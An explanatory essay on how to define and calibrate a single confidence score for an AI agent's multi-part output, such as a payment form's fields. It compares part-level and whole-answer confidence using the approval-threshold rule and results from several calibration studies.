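# What a single confidence score should mean for an agent's multi-part answer

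## One score, several parts and a decision to approve

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as reading documents, calling other software and filling in forms. Many agents return their result with a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the result is to be right. A person or another program then uses the score to decide whether to approve the result or send it for review.

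If an agent returns a single fact, such as the capital of a country, the score can only refer to that fact. But agents often return results with several parts. A payment form has a payee, an amount, a date and an account number, and any of these can be right while the others are wrong. A single score for the form could be the probability that a particular field is right or that all of them are, and these probabilities can differ greatly.

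*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example in which a language model extracts four fields from a one-sentence invoice. The model gets the vendor and the currency right, returns an impossible date (31 February) and misses the total by fifty cents. The paper's scoring tool gives the whole output 0.18 and the four fields 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. A reviewer who sees only the 0.18 knows to check the invoice but not where to look. The plain average of the field scores, 0.54, doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to check the invoice or find the errors in it.

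Other systems make the choice differently. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) sends individual fields from business invoices to human review. The invoices have 55 types of field, and the language model gets about a quarter of the fields wrong. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes chains of agents in which each agent passes on a report with a single confidence score for its answer. The next agent acts on that score automatically, with nobody there to ask what it meant.

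The same question comes up when an agent works through a task in many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, notes that earlier training methods tied the score to whether the current step was correct. Long tasks often have many valid routes, so "correct step" may not mean much. Hathidara instead trained a small model to predict whether the whole attempt would succeed. Before training, a step from a successful attempt outscored a step from a failed one about half the time, no better than chance. After training, it did so 68 to 85% of the time, depending on the environment. Some of that gain came from the score tracking how far along the attempt was, but the figure was still 63 to 81% after Hathidara adjusted for position and output length. So the choice of event affects what a model learns to report, as well as how people read it.

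A *part* is a component of an answer that can be right or wrong on its own, such as a field, a claim or a step. The *correctness vector* lists a one for each part that is right and a zero for each part that is wrong. For the invoice above, in the order vendor, date, amount, currency, it is (1, 0, 0, 1). An *event* is the statement whose probability a score gives. For this invoice, the event "the vendor is right" is true, and the event "all four fields are right" is false.

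Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can retry a failed call or change its plan, so a task can succeed even if one step fails. "Every step was right" and "the task got done" are therefore different events, and somebody has to decide which parts count.

### Calibration and sharpness

A score is *calibrated* if, among all the cases that receive score p, the event happens in a fraction p of them:

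P(event happens | score = p) = p, for every p in use.

*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) uses the standard example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 0.7 chance of rain, nobody can tell from that one day whether 0.7 was correct, but anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days with that forecast. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of cases, and it exists only relative to an event. Goh and Mueller call their numbers trustworthiness scores because they aim to catch errors and do not promise that outputs with a score of 0.18 are right 18% of the time.

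Calibration is also easy to achieve. Suppose an agent fills in forms and gets 60% of them entirely right. A program that prints 0.6 on every form without reading it is perfectly calibrated for the event "the whole form is right", but its score doesn't help anyone decide which forms to check. Kuleshov and Liang (2015) call such a forecaster "calibrated but useless" in *Calibrated Structured Prediction*.

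What the constant score lacks is *sharpness*, meaning how well the scores separate likely cases from unlikely ones. (Lin and colleagues trace the same distinction through the older forecasting literature, where it goes by the names refinement and resolution.) Kuleshov and Liang make it exact. Take all the cases that share a score and call the true frequency of the event among them T. Sharpness is the variance of T from case to case. Calibration error is the average squared gap between T and the score. The average squared error of the scores then splits up as

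squared error = uncertainty − sharpness + calibration error,

where uncertainty is the variance of the event itself, which no scorer can change.

Their numerical example has three equally common kinds of case. The event never happens in the first kind, always happens in the second, and happens half the time in the third, so the uncertainty is 0.25. A scorer that gives 0.5 to every case has no calibration error and no sharpness, so its squared error equals the uncertainty, 0.25. A scorer that gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 to the three kinds in that order has a calibration error of 0.03 but a sharpness of 0.167, the highest possible in this example. A scorer that gives 0 to the first kind and 0.75 to the other two is perfectly calibrated, with a sharpness of 0.125.

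The formula gives squared errors of about 0.113 for the second scorer and 0.125 for the third, so the second does better even though it is miscalibrated. Its fault is also easier to fix. With enough past cases, someone can look up the true frequencies and relabel 0.2 as 0, 0.8 as 1 and 0.4 as 0.5. Relabelling can't separate the two kinds of case that the third scorer has grouped together.

Here, "sharpness" has Kuleshov and Liang's sense, which depends on the outcomes as well as the forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use the word for how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. By their definition, someone who announces 0 or 1 at random is as sharp as possible, which is why they advise maximising sharpness *subject to calibration*.

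### Events of interest

So far "the event" has been a single thing. Kuleshov and Liang's main idea is that an answer with internal structure has many events, and somebody has to choose among them. They call the chosen ones the *events of interest*.

Their example is a program that reads four handwritten characters and returns the word "land". Five events are natural here: the whole word is right, the first letter is right, the second letter is right, and so on. In their figure, the word has a probability of 0.8, and the letters l, a, n and d have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8.

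Suppose the program had printed only "land, 0.9". The 0.9 would be correct for the second letter but too high for the whole word. Unless the output specifies which event the score refers to, nobody can check it, because nobody knows which frequency to compare it with.

The four illustrative letter probabilities multiply to about 0.52, well below the word's 0.8. A word cannot be right more often than its least certain letter, and 0.8 is exactly that limit. These numbers therefore describe a program whose letter mistakes are concentrated in the same few words.

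Even when the events are named, a calibration guarantee may average over several of them. Kuleshov and Liang's definition draws one event at random from the chosen set and requires calibration on average over cases and events together. They show that this average can hide errors on individual events. Suppose the first part of a two-part answer is right half the time and the second is always right. A program that gives both parts 0.75 is calibrated under the pooled definition, since three quarters of all parts are right. But its score is 25 points too high for the first part and 25 points too low for the second, so it would mislead a user who looks only at the first part.

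Jagannatha and Yu (2020), in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, apply the framework to language tasks and choose events according to what the people deploying the system need. For labeling each word of a sentence with its part of speech, they score the whole sequence of labels, because scoring each label separately is just ordinary calibration with a handful of categories. For finding names in a text, they score whether one particular name is right. The choice of event affects how accurate the confidence scores are. On the part-of-speech task, a standard language model's own probabilities for whole sentences were off by about 35 percentage points on average. A separate predictor that they trained for exactly that event reduced the gap to less than 2 points.

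### When to approve

A score matters because somebody uses it to make a decision. In the *approval decision*, they either review the answer or approve it. Reviewing it takes c, in money or time. Approving it loses nothing if the answer is right and L if it is wrong. For now, we assume that a reviewer finds and fixes every error, and that L is the same however the answer is wrong.

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Approving then costs (1 − p) × L on average, and reviewing costs c. Approving is the better choice, or at least no worse, when (1 − p) × L ≤ c, and rearranging gives the rule:

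approve when p ≥ 1 − c/L.

If a review costs $1 and a wrong approval costs $10, the confidence threshold for approving without review is 0.9. If a wrong approval costs $100, the threshold is 0.99. If a review costs as much as the mistake it would prevent, the threshold is zero and there is no point in reviewing anything.

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where Chow worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) when a machine should decline to classify an input. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state Chow's rule with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of rejection set to c: reject when the probability of the likeliest answer is at most 1 − c. This is the approval rule with both costs divided by L, except that it rejects when the two expected costs are equal. They observe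 that, with a threshold of 0.8, a true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. A rough score is therefore good enough for an approver as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. A constant score puts every case on the same side, so the approver reviews everything or nothing, however well calibrated the score is.

The assumption of perfect review comes from Chow's rule. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies systems that pass hard cases from one model to a second, treats the rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic short.

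A second simplification matters more here. According to Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Chow considered only a loss that depends on whether the answer is right or wrong. In the general version, which later authors worked out, the machine should accept when its *expected loss* is below the loss from rejecting. The probability of being right is enough to compute the expected loss in Chow's case, but it may not be enough with other kinds of loss. Franc and colleagues add that c and L can be hard to put in the same units, such as when comparing minutes of staff time with harm to a customer. An organisation can instead fix the average loss it will tolerate among approved cases, or the share of cases it wants to approve. They prove that the best strategy is still to apply a threshold to expected loss, possibly with a coin toss for cases exactly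 at the threshold.

### A payment form with ten fields

Suppose an agent fills in payment forms with ten fields and gets each field right 95% of the time. Reviewing a form costs 1 and approving one with any error costs 10, so the approver should approve a form when the chance that every field is right is at least 0.9.

Over 1,000 forms, the agent fills in 10,000 fields and gets 500 wrong. The number of forms with errors depends on how those 500 errors are distributed. If the agent never makes two mistakes on one form, 500 forms have one error each. If each field has an independent 5% risk of error, a form is entirely correct with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.599, so about 401 forms are expected to have errors. If the agent's only mistake is opening the wrong invoice, which makes all ten fields wrong, 50 forms are entirely wrong and the other 950 are correct.

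| How the errors fall | Forms with an error, per 1,000 | Chance that the whole form is right | Decision at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two on one form | 500 | 50% | Review |
| Independently | about 401 | about 60% | Review |
| Always all together | 50 | 95% | Approve |

In all three rows, a score of 0.95 on each field is perfectly calibrated. Someone who saw only the ten field scores could not tell the three agents apart, but the right decision changes from row to row. Anyone who put 0.95 straight into the approval rule would approve every form from all three agents. The example deliberately gives every form the same scores, so it has no sharpness and only the choice of event can make a difference.

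The first and last rows are extremes, and real systems probably fall between them. In Kuleshov and Liang's handwriting experiment, the program got 84% of the letters and 45% of the eight-letter words right. If the errors had been independent, only about 25% of the words would have been right, so the mistakes did cluster, though far from completely.

The single score on such a form has four main candidate meanings. *Part-level confidence*, also called marginal confidence, is the probability that one named part is right, whether or not the others are. *Whole-answer confidence*, or joint confidence, is the probability that every part that counts is right. Under *top-label calibration*, which Gupta and Ramdas proposed, the score is how often this particular answer is right among the cases where the agent gave the same answer with the same score. Under *decision calibration*, the approver's losses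 determine which event the score refers to, and the losses the approver computes from the forecasts must equal the real ones on average, for a stated set of loss functions and decision rules.

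## The case for scoring each part

People who favour part-level confidence point out that a reviewer who sees a score of 0.7 for a four-sentence answer still doesn't know which sentence to check. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, call such a number "not actionable" for this reason. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), many programmers commented that a single score for a whole block of AI-written code would not help them find errors, and one said that "if it is not 100 percent correct, we still need to debug it".

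Marking the doubtful parts of an answer doesn't guarantee that people will catch the mistakes, though. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a language model. Those who saw uncertainty marked on single tokens (words or pieces of words) agreed with the model more often, apparently without getting better at spotting its errors. When the marks covered relations, a coarser unit, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. A token is smaller than a field or a claim, so the experiment doesn't settle how well scoring those parts works, but it shows that people may treat a detailed score as a substitute for checking.

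Another argument is that a longer answer can be less likely to be entirely right even when each part is just as accurate. The agent with independent errors got about 60% of its ten-field forms entirely right. If the forms had 50 fields and the agent handled each field just as well, that share would fall to about 8%. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) describes a related length bias in the probability that a language model assigns to its whole output.

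Goh and Mueller measured accuracy by field and by document. On a task with 56 categories of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but 46% of documents entirely right. On a financial news task with seven categories, it got 94.9% of fields and 70% of documents right. So GPT-5 did better on the first task by field but worse by document. The lower document score is still informative, because a longer form has more places for a mistake, but scoring each part separates the quality of the parts from the length of the answer.

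Scoring parts also yields more labels from each answer. To calibrate scores for the regions of a photograph (sky, road, person and so on), Kuleshov and Liang used 300 labelled images with about 100 regions each. That gives roughly 30,000 right-or-wrong labels for regions, but only 300 for whole images. Errors in regions of the same image may be correlated, so the 30,000 labels may give less information than 30,000 independent ones.

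The last argument is about losses. Suppose a wrong part i costs ℓᵢ, the costs add up, and pᵢ is the probability that part i is right. The expected loss from approving the answer is then

ℓ₁(1 − p₁) + ℓ₂(1 − p₂) + … + ℓₙ(1 − pₙ),

and the approver should approve when this sum is at most the cost of a review. The formula holds however the errors depend on each other, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Take the three agents that each got 95% of the fields right on a ten-field form. If every wrong field costs $3, all three lose $1.50 per form on average, whether their mistakes are scattered or all fall on the same few forms. With an additive loss, the approver can ignore the differences that mattered so much when a single mistake spoiled the form.

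*On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) states that when the loss is the number of wrong labels, the best way to choose an answer is to apply a threshold to each label's own probability, whether or not the labels are independent.

### Calibration for each kind of part, and for all parts pooled

"Part-level calibration" can mean two things. Let Zₖ be 1 if the part of kind k is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Sₖ be its score. On a payment form, the kinds could be the payee, the amount, the date and so on. Scores are calibrated *for each kind* if

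P(Zₖ = 1 | Sₖ = p) = p, for every kind k and every p in use.

So among all the payees with a score of 0.9, 90% are right, and the same goes for amounts and dates. Scores are calibrated when *pooled* if the equation holds for a part drawn at random from all kinds:

P(Z = 1 | S = p) = p, for every p in use.

Among all parts given a score p, the fraction that are correct is an average of the fractions for each kind of part, weighted by each kind's share of the parts with that score. If the scores are calibrated for every kind, the pooled scores are too. But the pooled scores can be calibrated even when the scores for separate kinds are not, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

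Confidence scores can be calibrated when pooled across parts but wrong for each part, as Kuleshov and Liang's two-part counterexample shows. Suppose an agent extracts an amount, which is right half the time, and a currency, which is always right, and gives both a score of 0.75. Over 1,000 answers, 500 amounts and 1,000 currencies are right. That is 1,500 of 2,000 parts, or 75%, so the pooled scores are perfectly calibrated. But 0.75 is too high for the amounts and too low for the currencies.

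A reviewer who checks every part that scores below 0.7 would check nothing and let 500 wrong amounts through. With a threshold of 0.8, the reviewer would check all 2,000 parts, including 1,000 currencies that are never wrong. Scores of 0.5 for amounts and 1 for currencies would be calibrated in both senses, and the reviewer could check only the amounts. These scores would also cut the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.125. All of that improvement comes from sharpness, since the pooled calibration error was already zero.

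Per-kind calibration is therefore the more useful guarantee, but it requires kinds that recur from one answer to the next. A form's named fields meet this requirement, but a biography written by a language model has no fixed list of claims, so someone has to group them another way, such as by topic or position in the text.

### Scores for document fields

ExtractConf, the system that Kumar built for invoices, scores each field by having the same language model, GPT-4o, read the document twice with different prompts. The first prompt calls for the value of a named field, so the model tends to invent one if the field is missing or unclear. With the second prompt, the model scans the page and lists the values it finds. It invents fewer values this way but tends to miss fields that don't stand out. Because the two readings fail in different ways, a disagreement between them suggests that the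 value may be wrong.

ExtractConf then computes 40 signals for each field. Some come from the model's token probabilities, and others record whether the two readings agree. Others use optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts the page image to text and gives a confidence score for each word. The OCR signals include whether the extracted value appears anywhere in the text. Further signals measure how sharp the image is around the value and how far apart on the page the two readings found it. A classifier built from decision trees and trained on 1,072 labelled fields turns these signals into a score. An optional last step, isotonic regression, replaces the raw scores with frequencies observed on held-out fields, without reversing their order.

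Kumar compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right field gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would get an AUC of 0.5. The other measure here is *expected calibration error*, which groups the fields into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of fields that are right, giving fuller bins more weight.

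| Method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| ExtractConf, raw | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| ExtractConf, after isotonic regression | 0.926 | 0.034 |

Raw ExtractConf ranks fields far better than the simpler methods, but its scores match true frequencies less closely than the model's own stated confidence does. Relabelling the scores corrects most of this error and barely worsens the ranking.

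The comparison is a little unfair to token probabilities, since ExtractConf learned from labelled fields and the simpler methods did not. When Kumar trained the same kind of classifier on only token statistics and field type, it reached 0.880, so most of the gain over 0.705 didn't need the second reading or the page image. A classifier trained on only the OCR signals and field type did slightly better, at 0.896. Kumar's explanation is that a language model can copy a smudged or misread number with high confidence, whereas the OCR signals reflect the smudge.

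The invoices are also a real example of the gap between pooled and per-kind calibration. Numeric fields were well calibrated, but free-text fields were overconfident at high scores, even though the classifier had each field's type as an input. The test set was too small to check each type separately, with 267 fields across 55 types, or about five of each. All of them came from a single model that is now old.

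Goh and Mueller's tool scores each field without labelled data. A second language model checks the output in five separate calls. Some calls score every field, while others list only the fields that look wrong, and the tool then scores listed fields 0.1 and the rest 0.9. It averages each field's scores across the calls. While designing the tool, Goh and Mueller found that a checker asked to judge a whole document systematically overlooked mistakes in certain fields, and that asking for a score on every field caught them. Scoring the parts can therefore help catch errors even for someone who only wants a verdict on the whole.

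### Scores for claims in long answers

With free text, the system must first decide what the parts are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, use sentences. They train a language model to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. A checking model compares each sentence with evidence and rates how factual it is, f, from 0 to 1. If c is the model's own score divided by 10, the reward for the sentence rises with

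f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

For a fully correct sentence, the expression is −0.11 at a score of 9 and −2.30 at a score of 1, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is highest when c equals f. Because f can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the score estimates how factual the sentence is. It is the probability of an event only if every sentence is either wholly right or wholly wrong.

On a set of questions about people, places and other entities, the trained Llama-3-8B model had a calibration error of 2.5 percentage points when it scored fixed text. LUQ, an earlier method that samples several answers and measures how well they agree, had an error of 21.5 points. The two ranked sentences about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.570 and 0.568 between score and factuality. The new method was about 20 times faster in a test with another model, because it needs only one answer. The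 untrained Llama model, when simply prompted for scores, had a calibration error of only 6 points, but its rank correlation was 0.09. It was close to giving every sentence the same score, which can be calibrated but doesn't show which sentences are more likely to be true.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns a confidence to each claim in an answer, such as a person's date of birth. Its method, CURE, trains a model in three stages. The model first learns to break its answer into relevant, checkable claims and give a confidence for each. Next, it learns from pairs of outputs with the same claims, where one output has corrected confidences. Finally, it is rewarded for correct claims, but this reward isn't applied to the tokens that express confidence. Liu and Wang separate the stages because rewarding accuracy and calibration together pushed about 95% of the confidence scores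 above 0.9.

On the FactBench test, CURE raised the AUC for claims from 0.541 to 0.667. A correct claim now got a higher confidence score than a wrong one about two times in three, which is still a weak guide to where the errors are. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute this to the original model giving low confidence to everything, which keeps calibration error low when most claims are wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original model also ranked the biography claims slightly better (0.691 against 0.676).

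Language models usually do the checking in such studies, and they make mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem by using SALT, a benchmark of six tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer. The tasks include multiplying matrices, writing out the complement of a DNA sequence and predicting what a program returns. The 1,748 answers contain 54,797 parts, and a program checks whether each part exactly matches the correct answer.

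In tests of more than 50 models, using the average token probability as the score gave a calibration error that grew from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell as the answer went on, partly because earlier mistakes led to later ones. In the DNA task, corrupting earlier parts of the answer made the next part more likely to be wrong. Some of the fall may also come from marking strictly by position, since one skipped item can make everything after it count as wrong.

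Replacing raw scores with the frequencies observed in past answers reversed the trend. The error became high at the start and much lower through most of the answer. This looks like the example of the amount and the currency again, with early and late parts as the two kinds. The correction pooled all positions, and a frequency table built mostly from later parts will probably misjudge the first few.

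SALT also directly tests whether part scores show where the error is. A reviewer checking one answer needs its wrong parts to score lower than its right parts. For many models, the AUC within single answers was only between 0.45 and 0.7. Figures that compare parts from different answers can be higher because they also reflect how well the scores separate easy answers from hard ones. ExtractConf's 0.928 is such a figure, and part of it may come from separating clean scans from blurred ones. In SALT, whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, were easier to rank than single entries, so the smallest part isn't necessarily the best one to score.

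Claim scores do worst when a question misleads the model. Abbasli and colleagues split answers into claims of at most 15 words and calibrated a score for each. With GPT-4o on ordinary trivia, the claim scores had a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for a standard rescaling of the whole answer's probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the claim scores had an error of 0.412 and the rescaled answer score 0.118. GPT-4o stated the false claims fluently and with high confidence, and splitting its answers into claims didn't lower that confidence. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rescaled answer score was better calibrated on both tests.

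### The approver who signs for the whole answer

An accountant signs a payment form as a whole, so if any wrong field could misdirect the money, she needs to know the chance that every field is right. She can't get that from the average score per field. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the personal information fields right, but more than half of its documents contained at least one error.

Even perfectly calibrated scores for every field may not be enough for her. The same ten scores of 0.95 were calibrated for three agents whose forms were entirely right 50%, 60% and 95% of the time. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) makes the general point for a loss that is the same whether one label or every label is wrong. The separate probabilities aren't enough to minimise that loss unless the labels are independent.

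Defenders of part scores reply that asking for a single score was a mistake. Liu and Wang call a single confidence score for a long answer "insufficient" because uncertainty varies from claim to claim. Abbasli and colleagues want the user to be able to look up evidence for a doubtful claim or pass it to a human, which requires a score for each claim.

This is a good reply if the accountant can correct the date and sign. It is much weaker if her software offers only "approve" and "review" for the whole form and every error does equal harm. She then has to turn ten numbers into one decision, perhaps by multiplying them or taking the lowest. The right method depends on how the errors are correlated, which she can't learn from the list.

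## The case for scoring the whole answer

Whole-answer confidence gives the accountant the number her decision depends on, which is the chance that everything that matters on the form is right. A correct date doesn't help if the payment goes to the wrong account.

She can also use this score directly in the approval rule. At the threshold of 0.9, it gives the right decision for all three agents that filled in the ten-field forms. She doesn't have to know how the errors cluster, because a calibrated whole-answer score already reflects this. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues more generally that developers must test confidence at the level where people use it. For example, high confidence in each token of a bank statement doesn't make it likely that the software has put a sum in the right column.

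Lonkar also drops the assumption that reviewers catch every error. If an error remains after review with probability r, reviewing is the cheaper choice when

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the probability of being right. Lonkar states this for a single field, but the algebra is the same for a whole form. If errors remain in 5% of reviewed forms, the accountant's threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.85, since a review is now worth less.

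### The preface paradox

It may seem inconsistent to trust every field on a form but doubt that the whole form is correct. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes the same puzzle for a book. An author believes each statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in the new book is false. Those beliefs can't all be true, yet the author seems to have good reasons for each.

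Makinson tentatively suggested that each of an author's beliefs can be rational even when the whole set is not. He admitted that this is awkward, because the author would then have to change some rational beliefs to have a rational set.

The conflict disappears if the author assigns probabilities to the statements instead of simply believing them. Suppose the book has 500 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true. The author should expect five false ones, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that the whole book is right is about 0.7%. The author can therefore give 0.99 to every statement and 0.007 to the book without contradiction.

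Makinson (2012) returns to the puzzle in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, alongside a lottery example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Each ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing, but the chance that they all lose is zero. Kyburg concluded that accepting each of several uncertain statements doesn't entitle someone to accept all of them together.

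Approving a form means accepting all its fields together. If an agent makes exactly one mistake on every ten-field form, in a random field, a score of 0.9 for each field is perfectly calibrated even though every form contains a mistake.

### Deciding what "all correct" means

Lonkar defines the score as the probability that a document's "complete critical fact set" is correct. The people using the system have to decide which facts are critical before anyone can check this. Lonkar suggests five classes, from cosmetic details to facts with legal or safety consequences. A fact's class depends on how it is used. A date might matter only moderately in a search index but be critical if it sets a filing deadline. For a payment form, the critical set might be the payee, account number, amount and currency, but not a memo line.

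Lonkar wants these choices fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Otherwise, a developer could raise the score by deciding that the fields the agent gets wrong aren't critical.

A weighted average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the account number has 10% of the weight. An agent that always gets only that field wrong scores 0.9, while one that gets each field right 85% of the time scores 0.85. The first agent scores higher but sends every payment to the wrong account. Lonkar proves that any weighted average with at least two components allows reversals like this, and therefore sets separate limits on critical errors.

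The users must also decide which differences are harmless. Two formats for the same date can count as equal, but a debit and a credit can't. In Lonkar's framework, an amount is correct only if its unit, period, sign and owner are right too. If a report gives figures in thousands of dollars, reading "480" as $480 is wrong even though every digit matches.

One of Goh and Mueller's insurance examples shows how a minor grading decision can determine whether a whole answer counts as correct. A shopkeeper reports that a customer slipped in the store. GPT-4.1-mini extracts the claim correctly except for one field, where it lists an insured object with an invented identifier and no useful details. The reference answer leaves that field empty, so the whole extraction counts as wrong. An insurer that ignores the field might reasonably count the extraction as right.

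Mistakes in the reference answers also distort whole-answer scores more than scores for single fields. Goh and Mueller found substantial errors in every public benchmark of this kind that they reviewed, such as a lease "end date" recorded as "five years". If just 1% of reference values are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 43% of documents with 56 fields will contain at least one wrong value.

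An agent can recover from a failed step, so someone must also decide whether a repaired mistake counts. If the agent corrects a wrong account number before submitting the form, the accountant has no reason to mind. If it sent the money to the wrong account and then recovered it, she might well count the mistake, because it had consequences before the repair. An agent can also do every step properly and still fail because the bank's system is down.

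So the probability that the task succeeded is usually closer to what an approver needs than the probability that every step was right, provided that success includes not causing harm along the way. Requiring every step to be right lowers the score for mistakes the agent repaired harmlessly, and it leaves out failures caused by something outside the steps.

### Calibrating the event directly

Once the event is clear, a developer can calibrate a score for it without scoring the parts. Multiplying the parts' probabilities gives the right number only if their errors are independent. In Kuleshov and Liang's procedure, the developer starts with past cases that the original program did not train on. For each case, the developer records a one if the event happened and a zero if it didn't, along with features, which are measurements that will also be available for new cases. A second program then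 learns to predict the ones and zeros from the features, minimizing squared error.

This second program can be very simple. One version finds the 100 past cases whose features are most similar to those of the new case. If the event happened in 83 of them, the score is 0.83.

Kuleshov and Liang tested the procedure on handwriting from 150 people. They used 2,000 words to train the original reader and another 2,000 to test the scores, and drew the recalibration cases from the rest. The table gives the squared error of the score for whether the whole word is right.

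| Information behind the score | Squared error |
|---|---|
| The reader's own probability, uncorrected | 0.210 |
| Confidence in the least certain letter | 0.206 |
| Gap between the best and second-best word | 0.131 |
| Word length and presence in a dictionary | 0.042 |
| All features | 0.040 |

The reader got 45% of the words right, so a constant score of 0.45 would have had an error of about 0.248. The reader's own probability and a score based on the weakest letter did only a little better. The larger improvement came from the dictionary check, which applies to the whole word, so a score built only from letter probabilities would miss it. Word length can't have helped if every word had eight letters, as the paper states.

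For single letters, the procedure cut the squared error from 0.302 to 0.108. Giving every letter a score of 0.84, the share of letters the reader got right, would have achieved most of that gain, with an error of about 0.134. The final score's error was about 20% lower than a constant score's for letters and 84% lower for words. In this experiment, the whole answer was easier to judge than its parts.

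Forms may offer similar checks. Lonkar lists several, such as whether an invoice's total equals its subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. A developer could use the result as a feature for the whole-answer score, but it would be less decisive than the dictionary, because the original invoice may contain an arithmetic mistake and wrong numbers can add up by chance.

Kuleshov and Liang found another advantage of calibrating for a single event. When they classified photographs into ten categories, calibrating the probability that the chosen category was right worked better than an existing method that first calibrated a probability for every category.

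### Scoring an agent's whole attempt

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, predicts whether an attempt succeeded. It uses the token probabilities from every step because an agent can make a bad choice early and then write a confident final answer based on it.

The method reduces each attempt to 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step or how much it varies within a step. Others cover the first and last steps, the number of steps and the amount of text. A logistic regression then weights the features and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. One version drops features that don't help. Zhang and colleagues chose such a simple model partly because each attempt takes a lot of resources to run and yields only one label.

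They tested it on eight benchmarks. The table compares the version that drops features with the agent's stated confidence, on three of them: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (difficult science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, new method | AUC, stated | AUC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
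| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The result for Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than its calibration error suggests. The AUC barely improved, so most of the method's gain probably came from learning that the agent usually failed. That is more useful than an agent that is confident about everything, but it gives an approver little help in choosing which answers to check. The labels also limit how precise these figures can be, because another language model judged whether attempts succeeded, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time.

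Zhang and colleagues also tried moving a trained scorer to new tasks. A scorer trained on SimpleQA did well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, with a calibration error of 0.070, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. But when they trained a scorer on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error was 0.504. Its AUC was 0.645, almost the same as for a scorer trained on the exam. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the different style of reasoning that multiple-choice questions call for. Because the AUC barely changed, I suspect a simpler explanation, that the scores were in a reasonable order but at the wrong level for a much harder test.

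A scorer trained on seven of the benchmarks together had a calibration error of 0.118 on the eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use. A scorer trained directly on GAIA had a higher calibration error, 0.142, but ranked attempts better, with an AUC of 0.686 against 0.647.

Hathidara's training, which teaches the agent itself to state its chance of success at every step, runs several attempts at each task and waits to see how they end. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for the score is 1 − (c − Y)². When the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

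1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c equals p. The agent therefore does best by stating the true probability.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Hathidara trained an agent with four versions of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of this gain came from the agent learning to report lower confidence, which fell from an average of 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant score of 0.057 would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

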